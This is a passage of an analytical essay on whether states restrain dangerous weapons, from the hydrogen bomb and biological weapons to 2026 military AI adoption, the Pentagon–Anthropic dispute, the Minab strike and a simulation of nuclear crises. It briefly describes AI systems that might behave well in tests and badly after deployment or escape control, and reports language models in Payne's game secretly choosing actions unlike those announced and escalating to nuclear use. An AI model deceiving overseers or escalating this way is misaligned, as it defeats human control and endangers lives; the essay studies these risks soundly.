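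*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* summarises the view of the bomb's supporters, who feared that if only the Soviet Union had one, the United States would at best become a second-class power and at worst have in effect surrendered. According to a 1949 memorandum in the State Department's published records, the weapon's military benefits "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections. Gordon Arneson, an adviser to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson listened to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half but was not persuaded. Acheson asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?"

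Earlier talks had also left Acheson with little hope of an agreement. In 1946 the United States had offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international body took control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union instead proposed a ban without inspections. Arneson told the Truman Library that Soviet leaders did not want inspectors to discover how weak their country was. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states often reject arms control because it would expose too much about them.

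Truman met his three advisers about the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. He had already made up his mind, according to Oxford University Press, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. He told the public that the country had to be able to defend itself against any aggressor, and that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

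Truman had formally approved only a first step. NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) describes a letter in which he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy review he ordered the same day, quotes a warning that even a feasibility programme might prejudge the larger decisions that followed. The warning was justified. About five weeks later, in early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the weapon, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

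The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The American weapons physicist Herbert York replied to this kind of argument that the United States could have waited anyway, since it could have caught up after a Soviet test before the delay mattered. If York was right, Truman could have safely held back even against a rival that was certain to race. Truman did not think so, and his decision to go ahead is strong evidence that fear of a rival can outweigh expert warnings when a state is choosing whether to build a weapon.

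### Opposite choices about biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not wait for a treaty or demand that the Soviet Union go first. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His decision is the best historical support for the claim that a rational state will reject a weapon that could harm its owner.

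Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers doubted that germs would be useful in battle, because their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". The restraint came from civilians, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some biological capability. That does not fit the restraint argument, which would lead us to expect caution from commanders.

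The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible for the outbreak.

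The Soviet Union prepared to produce smallpox as a weapon, which is particularly hard to reconcile with the argument that rational states will hold back from dangerous uses. Unlike anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, smallpox is contagious, so an epidemic could easily have returned to the Soviet Union. The leadership could vaccinate soldiers and other essential people, but it could not have been sure of protecting everyone.

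Mistrust was part of the reason the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He visited former American weapons sites in 1991 and found them abandoned or converted to other uses, which convinced him he had been wrong. More openness in the 1970s might have persuaded others sooner, though some Soviet generals would probably have wanted the weapons anyway.

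The United States gave up biological weapons without any assurance that the Soviet Union would do the same, and the Soviet Union broke a treaty banning them, under which nobody could verify compliance. For twenty years American restraint failed to stop the Soviet program, yet the United States did not resume its own. This outcome was better than a prisoner's dilemma would predict, but it was possible only because the United States did not need biological weapons to feel safe.

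### Weapons that alarmed their own builders

Project Pluto, which began in 1957, was an American attempt to build a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The missile would have flown very long distances at low altitude and about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on the way. The reactor had almost no shielding, to save weight, so it would have spread radiation over any country it crossed, including allies. Engineers ran a full-scale engine at more than 500 megawatts for about five minutes in May 1964.

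The government cancelled the project that July, after spending about $260 million. Nobody had found a safe place to fly the missile. One proposal was to test it over the Pacific and then sink the reactor there. Officials also worried that the missile would provoke the Soviet Union into building its own. But the most important reason was probably that ballistic missiles could already reach Soviet targets faster and more cheaply. If ballistic missiles had failed, the Air Force might have tolerated much more danger.

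The Soviet Union held back in a different way with the largest bomb ever tested. It had designed the bomb to yield 100 megatons, but for the test over the Arctic on 30 October 1961, its scientists replaced uranium in the outer layers with lead. This halved the yield to about 50 megatons, greatly reduced the fallout, and gave the bomber's crew a better chance of escaping. Khrushchev had said that a full-strength explosion might break windows in his own country.

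This shows that a government can accept limits on a test to protect its own people. But the Soviet Union had just ended a three-year pause in testing, and a 50-megaton explosion was already more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The extra power its leaders gave up had little military or political value. Similarly, an AI developer might agree to train a somewhat smaller model that was still far beyond anything it knew how to control.

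Russia has since revived the idea behind Project Pluto. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik alongside the Poseidon torpedo, both meant to get past American missile defences. In August 2019 an explosion killed five nuclear specialists during work that American officials linked to Burevestnik. Russia kept developing the missile, and in October 2025 it announced that Burevestnik had flown about 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours and that it had also tested Poseidon.

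The United States abandoned a nuclear-powered missile when it had better ways to retaliate, and Russia pursued one because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. This supports Horowitz's view that states take greater risks with their nuclear forces when they feel insecure. It also means one country's decision to give up a weapon may not last once another country sees a use for the weapon.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

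No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, even though several have fought wars while holding weapons that could have destroyed their enemies. This is the strongest evidence for restraint in using such weapons once states have them.

Arneson thought the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because both knew it would be "mutual suicide". That explains much of the later Cold War, but not its first years, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs or no good way to drop them on American cities. The United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its enemies could not retaliate in kind.

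Truman also gave moral reasons for holding back. On 10 August 1945 he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he disliked the thought of killing "all those kids". In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this feeling grew into a "nuclear taboo", which made leaders reluctant to use the bomb even when retaliation was unlikely. Others give more weight to a shortage of suitable targets and fear of setting a precedent.

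The taboo against using nuclear weapons was not strong at first. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Secretary of State George Marshall asked Arneson whether he would bomb Leningrad if the United States went to war and used atomic weapons. Arneson said yes, thought about it overnight at Marshall's request, and said yes again. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain to make the Soviet Union think they carried atomic bombs, but Arneson said they did not.

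When Truman would not rule out using the atomic bomb in Korea in 1950, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. Arneson told the Truman Library that American officials refused to accept a formal duty to consult Britain. They agreed only to keep Attlee informed and to issue a statement hoping the bomb would never be necessary. Truman did not use the bomb in Korea, although he had not promised to refrain.

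Nuclear weapons deter enemies without being fired, so states give up less by not using them than they would by not using most military AI, which has to run to be useful. Nuclear weapons are more comparable to AI systems so dangerous that states would value them mainly for the threat of switching them on.

### The Dead Hand

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles in Europe might kill them before they could order a nuclear response. So they built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985.

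Former Soviet officers have described how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. In a crisis, the leadership could activate it in advance. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and checked whether it could still contact the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, sending launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

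Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, with no officers in the bunker. According to these accounts, the military rejected it as too dangerous. The Soviet Union therefore used machines to detect whether an attack had destroyed its leadership but left the decision to respond to people. This was real but limited restraint, because the officers would have been cut off from everyone else and would have had little except the machines' output to go on.

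Perimeter might even have made war less likely, because a leader who trusts that his country can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack. Foreigners would also have found it hard to anticipate a fault in the system, and they could not have told the version the Soviet Union deployed from the one it rejected.

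### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about what kept nuclear weapons from being used. Their debate, published in 1995 as *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, also bears on whether to trust states with other dangerous technologies.

Waltz thought nuclear weapons made almost any government cautious. Before they existed, a leader could start a war by overestimating his army, as European leaders did in 1914. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, he doesn't need a precise estimate of the balance of power, because if even a few warheads might get through, he could lose far more than he could gain. Waltz accepted that leaders could be foolish or cruel, but he thought they would still want to survive.

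Sagan replied that organisations, as well as leaders, control the weapons. Armed forces follow routines, protect their budgets and sometimes favour preventive war, as some American officers did in the early 1950s. Left to themselves, militaries may not even build the secure retaliatory forces that Waltz's argument depends on. Sagan notes that the American navy was slow to support missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the country's deterrent.

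He also expected accidents. Nuclear forces are complicated, and in a crisis they have to act so quickly that a small mistake can spread before anyone understands it. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

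A more dangerous alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, rated the warning highly reliable, and then reported four more launches.

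Petrov had only a few minutes. His job was to pass on the warning, not to launch anything, but his superiors would have had very little time to question what he told them. He thought it strange that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported that the alarm was false, though he was not certain. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

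Waltz's supporters can say that the system worked, because Petrov was cautious enough to reject an implausible warning and his superiors still had to make their own decision. Sagan's supporters can reply that a different officer might have followed the computer. Both points are fair, but the episode supports Sagan more, since the Soviet state did not plan for its safety to depend on Petrov's doubts. It also shows the value of keeping people in nuclear decisions if they are willing to distrust the software, though the experiments Horowitz cites suggest that many would not be.

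AI weakens Waltz's argument more than Sagan's. Waltz's depends on leaders being nearly certain that a mistake would be disastrous, and many are not certain of this about AI. Sagan's depends only on complicated technology and organisations with interests of their own.

### What a record without nuclear war can prove

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 might mean that states are reliably cautious, or it might mean that they have been lucky. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and equal to *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is

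(1 − *p*)^81.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1 per cent** | 92 per cent | 10 per cent |
| **1 per cent** | 44 per cent | 63 per cent |
| **3 per cent** | 8 per cent | 95 per cent |

The record makes an annual risk of 3 per cent look unlikely, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war so far, and would probably suffer one within the next century. The real risk also varies from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

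Survivorship bias also distorts the record. People who study it will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because a nuclear war or a burning atmosphere that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. The bias is less serious for a limited nuclear war, which would leave many people alive to record it. Near misses help show how often disaster came close, but governments keep many of them secret. Secrecy can also hide restraint, since officials may abandon an idea for a dangerous weapon before anyone outside hears of it.

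### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

After Hiroshima, leaders had seen that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and physicists could calculate roughly what a larger one would do. The physicists sometimes made serious errors, as in the Castle Bravo test, but they could measure the explosion afterwards and correct their theory. Hatz reports that several scholars see no international consensus on AI's dangers comparable to the response to Hiroshima.

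Researchers cannot rule out loss of control by comparing two well-understood quantities, as the 1946 calculation did for its question. They disagree about whether a dangerous system would try to escape. A capable system might also behave well during tests and badly after deployment, so the first clear evidence could arrive too late. Nobody could be sure the hydrogen bomb would work without testing it either, but a successful test carried no risk that the bomb would copy itself to another country.

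Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. They argue that AI is a tool for automating tasks or supporting decisions, not itself a weapon, and that companies use talk of an arms race to justify lower safety standards. They add that engineers developed strict limits on nuclear risk during the Cold War, when the arms race was real. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than one death per 10,000 people a year.

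Some AI developers discuss risks far above that standard. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, spread over ten years, gives each person about a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Kent argues for a much stricter limit on risks to all humanity. He calculates that, to match established policy on radiation, the chance of global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a quadrillion a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

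Khlaaf and Myers West are right that most military AI needs ordinary safety engineering more than nuclear strategy. Their objection is less convincing for a system that could act against its operators, since such a system might be dangerous whether or not anyone called it a weapon. Also, Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and governments accepted much greater risks when they tested bombs.

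The historical cases also differ from AI because the states that held back had alternatives. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, the United States gave up the Pluto missile because it had ballistic missiles, and Khrushchev could impress the world with a bomb tested at half its designed yield. A state that believes superintelligence will bring a decisive advantage has no comparable substitute. Its position is closer to Truman's in 1950, when he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, except that Truman could expect to keep control of his weapon.

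That difference could favour restraint if leaders believed it, but nobody knows whether they would. Hatz notes that historians have only one nuclear age to learn from, and that the surviving records may be biased. Even in that case, the scientists who feared igniting the atmosphere went ahead only after convincing themselves it was impossible. No government has yet had to decide what to do when its own experts say that a disaster of that size is likely and its rival is close behind.

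## How armed forces are using AI and AI chips now

Armed forces already use AI to pick targets, plan operations and do paperwork. If commanders believed AI could turn on them and acted on that belief, they would probably buy chips and ordinary software eagerly but hesitate over systems they couldn't predict. In 2026 eager buying is easy to find, but hesitation is less consistent, and some of the clearest examples in the United States came from a supplier.

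### What the Pentagon ordered in January

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its plans in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. It was one of three issued that day to make the armed forces "AI-first", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments to avoid.

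Hegseth's best-known line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He never defines alignment, which researchers would take to mean an AI system's aims. But he also complains about models with ideological "tuning" and about companies' usage policies, so he may have been thinking of chatbots that refuse requests as much as of systems that escape control. On either reading, he considers delay the greater danger, as the racing argument predicts.

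| Subject | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| **Speed** | Monthly reports on how fast seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI, with first demonstrations within six months |
| **New models** | The latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release |
| **Testing** | Removal of "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, by a board that can waive any rule not set by statute |
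| **Compute** | "Substantial resources" for more computing power, from data centres to devices in the field |
| **Contracts** | A clause allowing "any lawful use" in all contracts for AI services within 180 days |

The seven projects range from office software to combat. One would make AI models available to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years".

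The 30-day rule is the most striking order for anyone worried about control, because a month leaves little time to discover how a new model behaves in unusual conditions. Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and makes quick updates a main criterion for choosing suppliers, though he does not abolish testing, and rules set by Congress still apply.

The memorandum includes no compute budget or chip count. Hegseth plans to rely heavily on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, which would give the Pentagon access to enormous computing power without owning most of the hardware. Chip purchases are therefore a poor test of military intentions. The military may share chips with commercial users such as banks, so an inspector who counted only the military's own chips would miss most of what it could use.

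Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the memorandum rewards the rate of adoption rather than reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also wants to measure how much AI helps with missions and to collect operators' feedback within days. Operators would quickly report a useless tool, but their feedback would be much less likely to reveal one that works well a thousand times and then fails disastrously.

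In June President Trump signed a broader memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced a Biden-era policy and put fast adoption ahead of caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Yet it also contains the best evidence that officials are concerned about control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, work in conditions its makers did not expect, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable.

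These requirements would rule out a system likely to escape if somebody tests for them properly. The Biden administration relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. The new policy moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a term of contracts. Military testers can examine secret uses that civilians never see, but they also work for organisations ordered to move quickly. In Congress, however, both chambers' defence bills for fiscal 2026 called for teams to assess and oversee the military's AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

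### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" soon conflicted with the rules of Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using for classified work. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule the weapons out permanently. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits.

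In February Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy tamper with military systems. The administration also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down these measures and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not punish the company in its other business for refusing and for criticising the government.

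By 11 September the Pentagon already expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Two weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different rule. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. February's order has therefore been only partly reversed. Seventeen former officials from both parties asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

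Anthropic said Claude was too unreliable for a particular use, and the Pentagon punished it for saying so. The restraint argument assumes the reverse, that suppliers press unreliable systems on commanders, who refuse them. The Pentagon did worry about losing control of the model, but to the company that made it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing authorised work. That fear could lead the military to remove restrictions that also make a model safer.

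The episode is also a warning to other suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. A company that objects to a dangerous use could lose its contract to one that doesn't.

### Maven in the Iran war

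The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. American forces used it when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

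A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked them all. At an hour per target, this would have taken about 42 officers working round the clock, and planners had presumably chosen many of the targets before the war. However, O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators had an "exceedingly small" time to review each target.

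One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The rest is less certain:

| Question | State of the evidence in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Did American forces hit the school?** | Several news organisations cite American officials who say so |
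| **Did Maven propose the target?** | Bloomberg reported that it did |
| **Why did nobody catch the mistake?** | Press reports blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI |
| **Did a person approve the strike?** | The retired general David Petraeus believes so |
| **What did the Pentagon's inquiry find?** | The Pentagon has not published its findings |

The Bloomberg report and Petraeus's opinion come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

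If the mistake came from an out-of-date record of what the building was, an officer without AI could have made it too. In 1988, without AI, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

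Defenders of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for this. The rise in deaths does not show that AI caused it, since the military may have carried out more strikes, but Maven's defenders should be able to support their claim with evidence.

After Minab, the American command for the Middle East tightened its targeting procedures. It also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI may well be sensible, because software could detect that a supposed barracks has had a playground for years. The command's response also shows that armed forces tend to repair a system and keep using it after an accident that falls short of catastrophe, as the American military did with the Patriot and the Osprey.

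Faster targeting did not bring victory either. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the number of strikes with success. A rational military might conclude that faster targeting is less useful than it had hoped, though it could just as easily decide that it needs better AI.

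### China's military chips and AI

Evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is thinner and comes mostly from public tenders, patents and research papers. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They identified 97 different AI chips in 24 contracts, and American companies had designed nearly all of them.

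The United States has since restricted sales of the best chips, but Chinese military buyers have continued to look for them. Reuters reported in January 2024 that a PLA unit in the city of Wuxi had sought three of Nvidia's A100 chips and one H100. It also reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, had bought six A100s to train a model. A handful of chips can run a targeting program or a small research project, but is far too few to train a leading general model. These reports are therefore evidence that some restricted chips still reach buyers with military ties, but they don't show that the PLA is assembling the most dangerous hardware.

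They could also miss a great deal, because secret units don't advertise what they buy, contractors may supply chips as part of a larger system, and armed forces can rent computing power from civilian companies, as the Pentagon does. A count of military purchases would understate what the PLA could use in an emergency, because the government could presumably order a company like Alibaba to hand over a data centre.

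The PLA mainly describes its plans as "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and attack. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA bodies had issued about a dozen tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Tenders and laboratory results are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what its soldiers can do, because equipment may not work as well as its buyers hoped.

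Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found Chinese experts worried that military AI would not be trustworthy and that the PLA lacked the data, sensors and networks to make it work. These concerns resemble Horowitz's account of cautious commanders, but they are about AI failing in battle, and an army can fix such failures by spending more on AI.

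In papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats have described something much closer to loss of control. They define an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, strikes indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. The last feature shows that Chinese officials had thought about the danger by 2018. But a ban on weapons with all five features would barely constrain China, because no general wants a weapon that he can't switch off. China could still build weapons that choose their own targets, as long as they had an off switch.

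Domestic politics could make China either more or less willing to use military software that acts on its own. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, which gives it good reason to distrust such software. But Xi Jinping has also purged many senior officers, and a leader who distrusts his generals may want software that reliably carries out his orders. In November 2026 Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but neither China nor the United States can check whether the other's forces do so.

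### Human control of nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China made the commitment jointly in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. It remained in place after the American presidency changed hands, and a later statement by Donald Trump and Xi about humans in military decisions appears to go further.

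Pledges to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands are the clearest restraint that armed forces have shown over AI, and they cover the step where a mistake would be worst. They are also the easiest to make, because a leader gives up very little power by keeping the launch decision for himself. Under Horowitz's theory, we would expect such pledges from states that trust their ability to retaliate. North Korea has made no such pledge, which also fits the theory. Israel hasn't either, though probably more because of its policy of not admitting that it has nuclear weapons.

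The pledges cover the decision to launch but mostly not the advice behind it. A president could personally order a launch because software had misread a radar signal, and every government involved could still claim to have kept its word. Petrov's doubts mattered in 1983 because he had other evidence to compare with the computer's warning. If one AI model summarised the satellite data, the radar and the intelligence reports, an officer in his position might have no independent evidence to check the warning against.

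### Rules for autonomous weapons

States have found it harder to agree about conventional weapons. After five days of talks in Geneva, 128 of them agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 had wanted to negotiate a legally binding one, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the text and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) presents the result as a failure to rein in the weapons.

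The decision starts a process, which 13 years of discussion had failed to do, but it restrains no weapons in the meantime. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons were among those least willing to accept limits. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control would suggest this, because nobody can see from outside whether a drone is choosing its own target. An inspector would have to read the software, which the drone's owner could change the next day.

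A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has had similar results. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because each wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind its enemies.

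American policy on autonomous weapons may soon loosen. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it has never banned such weapons. NSPM-11 calls for the directive to be updated, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the update could radically change the American approach.

### How much armed forces spend

Scharre put AI at about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of its total request. In 2021 Georgetown researchers estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1 per cent of China's official defence budget.

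Neither figure suggests that armed forces were devoting most of their budgets to AI, but the American share is rising fast. The request for fiscal 2027 included about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, or 3.6 per cent of a total of roughly $1.5 trillion. Congress may grant less, and most of the money would go on aircraft, boats and other equipment that no one expects to escape control.

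Spending a small share of a military budget on AI is weak evidence of caution, because private investors have paid for the data centres and the training, and the Pentagon only has to pay to use the resulting models. In 2025 it gave four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts come to less than 0.1 per cent of its budget, but they gave it access to some of the most capable models in the world.

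### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In an experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike.

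On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described them in words, without numbering them, so the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate an accident, and informed only the side responsible.

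People often summarise the result by saying that the models chose nuclear use 95 per cent of the time. In Payne's breakdown, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear *signalling*, such as putting forces on alert or making threats. Actual use was less common:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
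|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones would destroy an enemy's homeland. The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Overall, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of 42 appearances, or about 76 per cent. The share of *games* with some nuclear use must be at least that high and could be close to 95 per cent, because a game counts if either side used nuclear weapons. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, after it had chosen something slightly less extreme. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

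GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model run a nuclear crisis, but they are a poor forecast of what one would do in a real war. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and all three models are now out of date. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with. He also gave the models characters to play, including a risk-taking leader, and had them compete for territory in a game with a winner. The models had nothing real to lose in a nuclear war, so they may have treated it as just another move.

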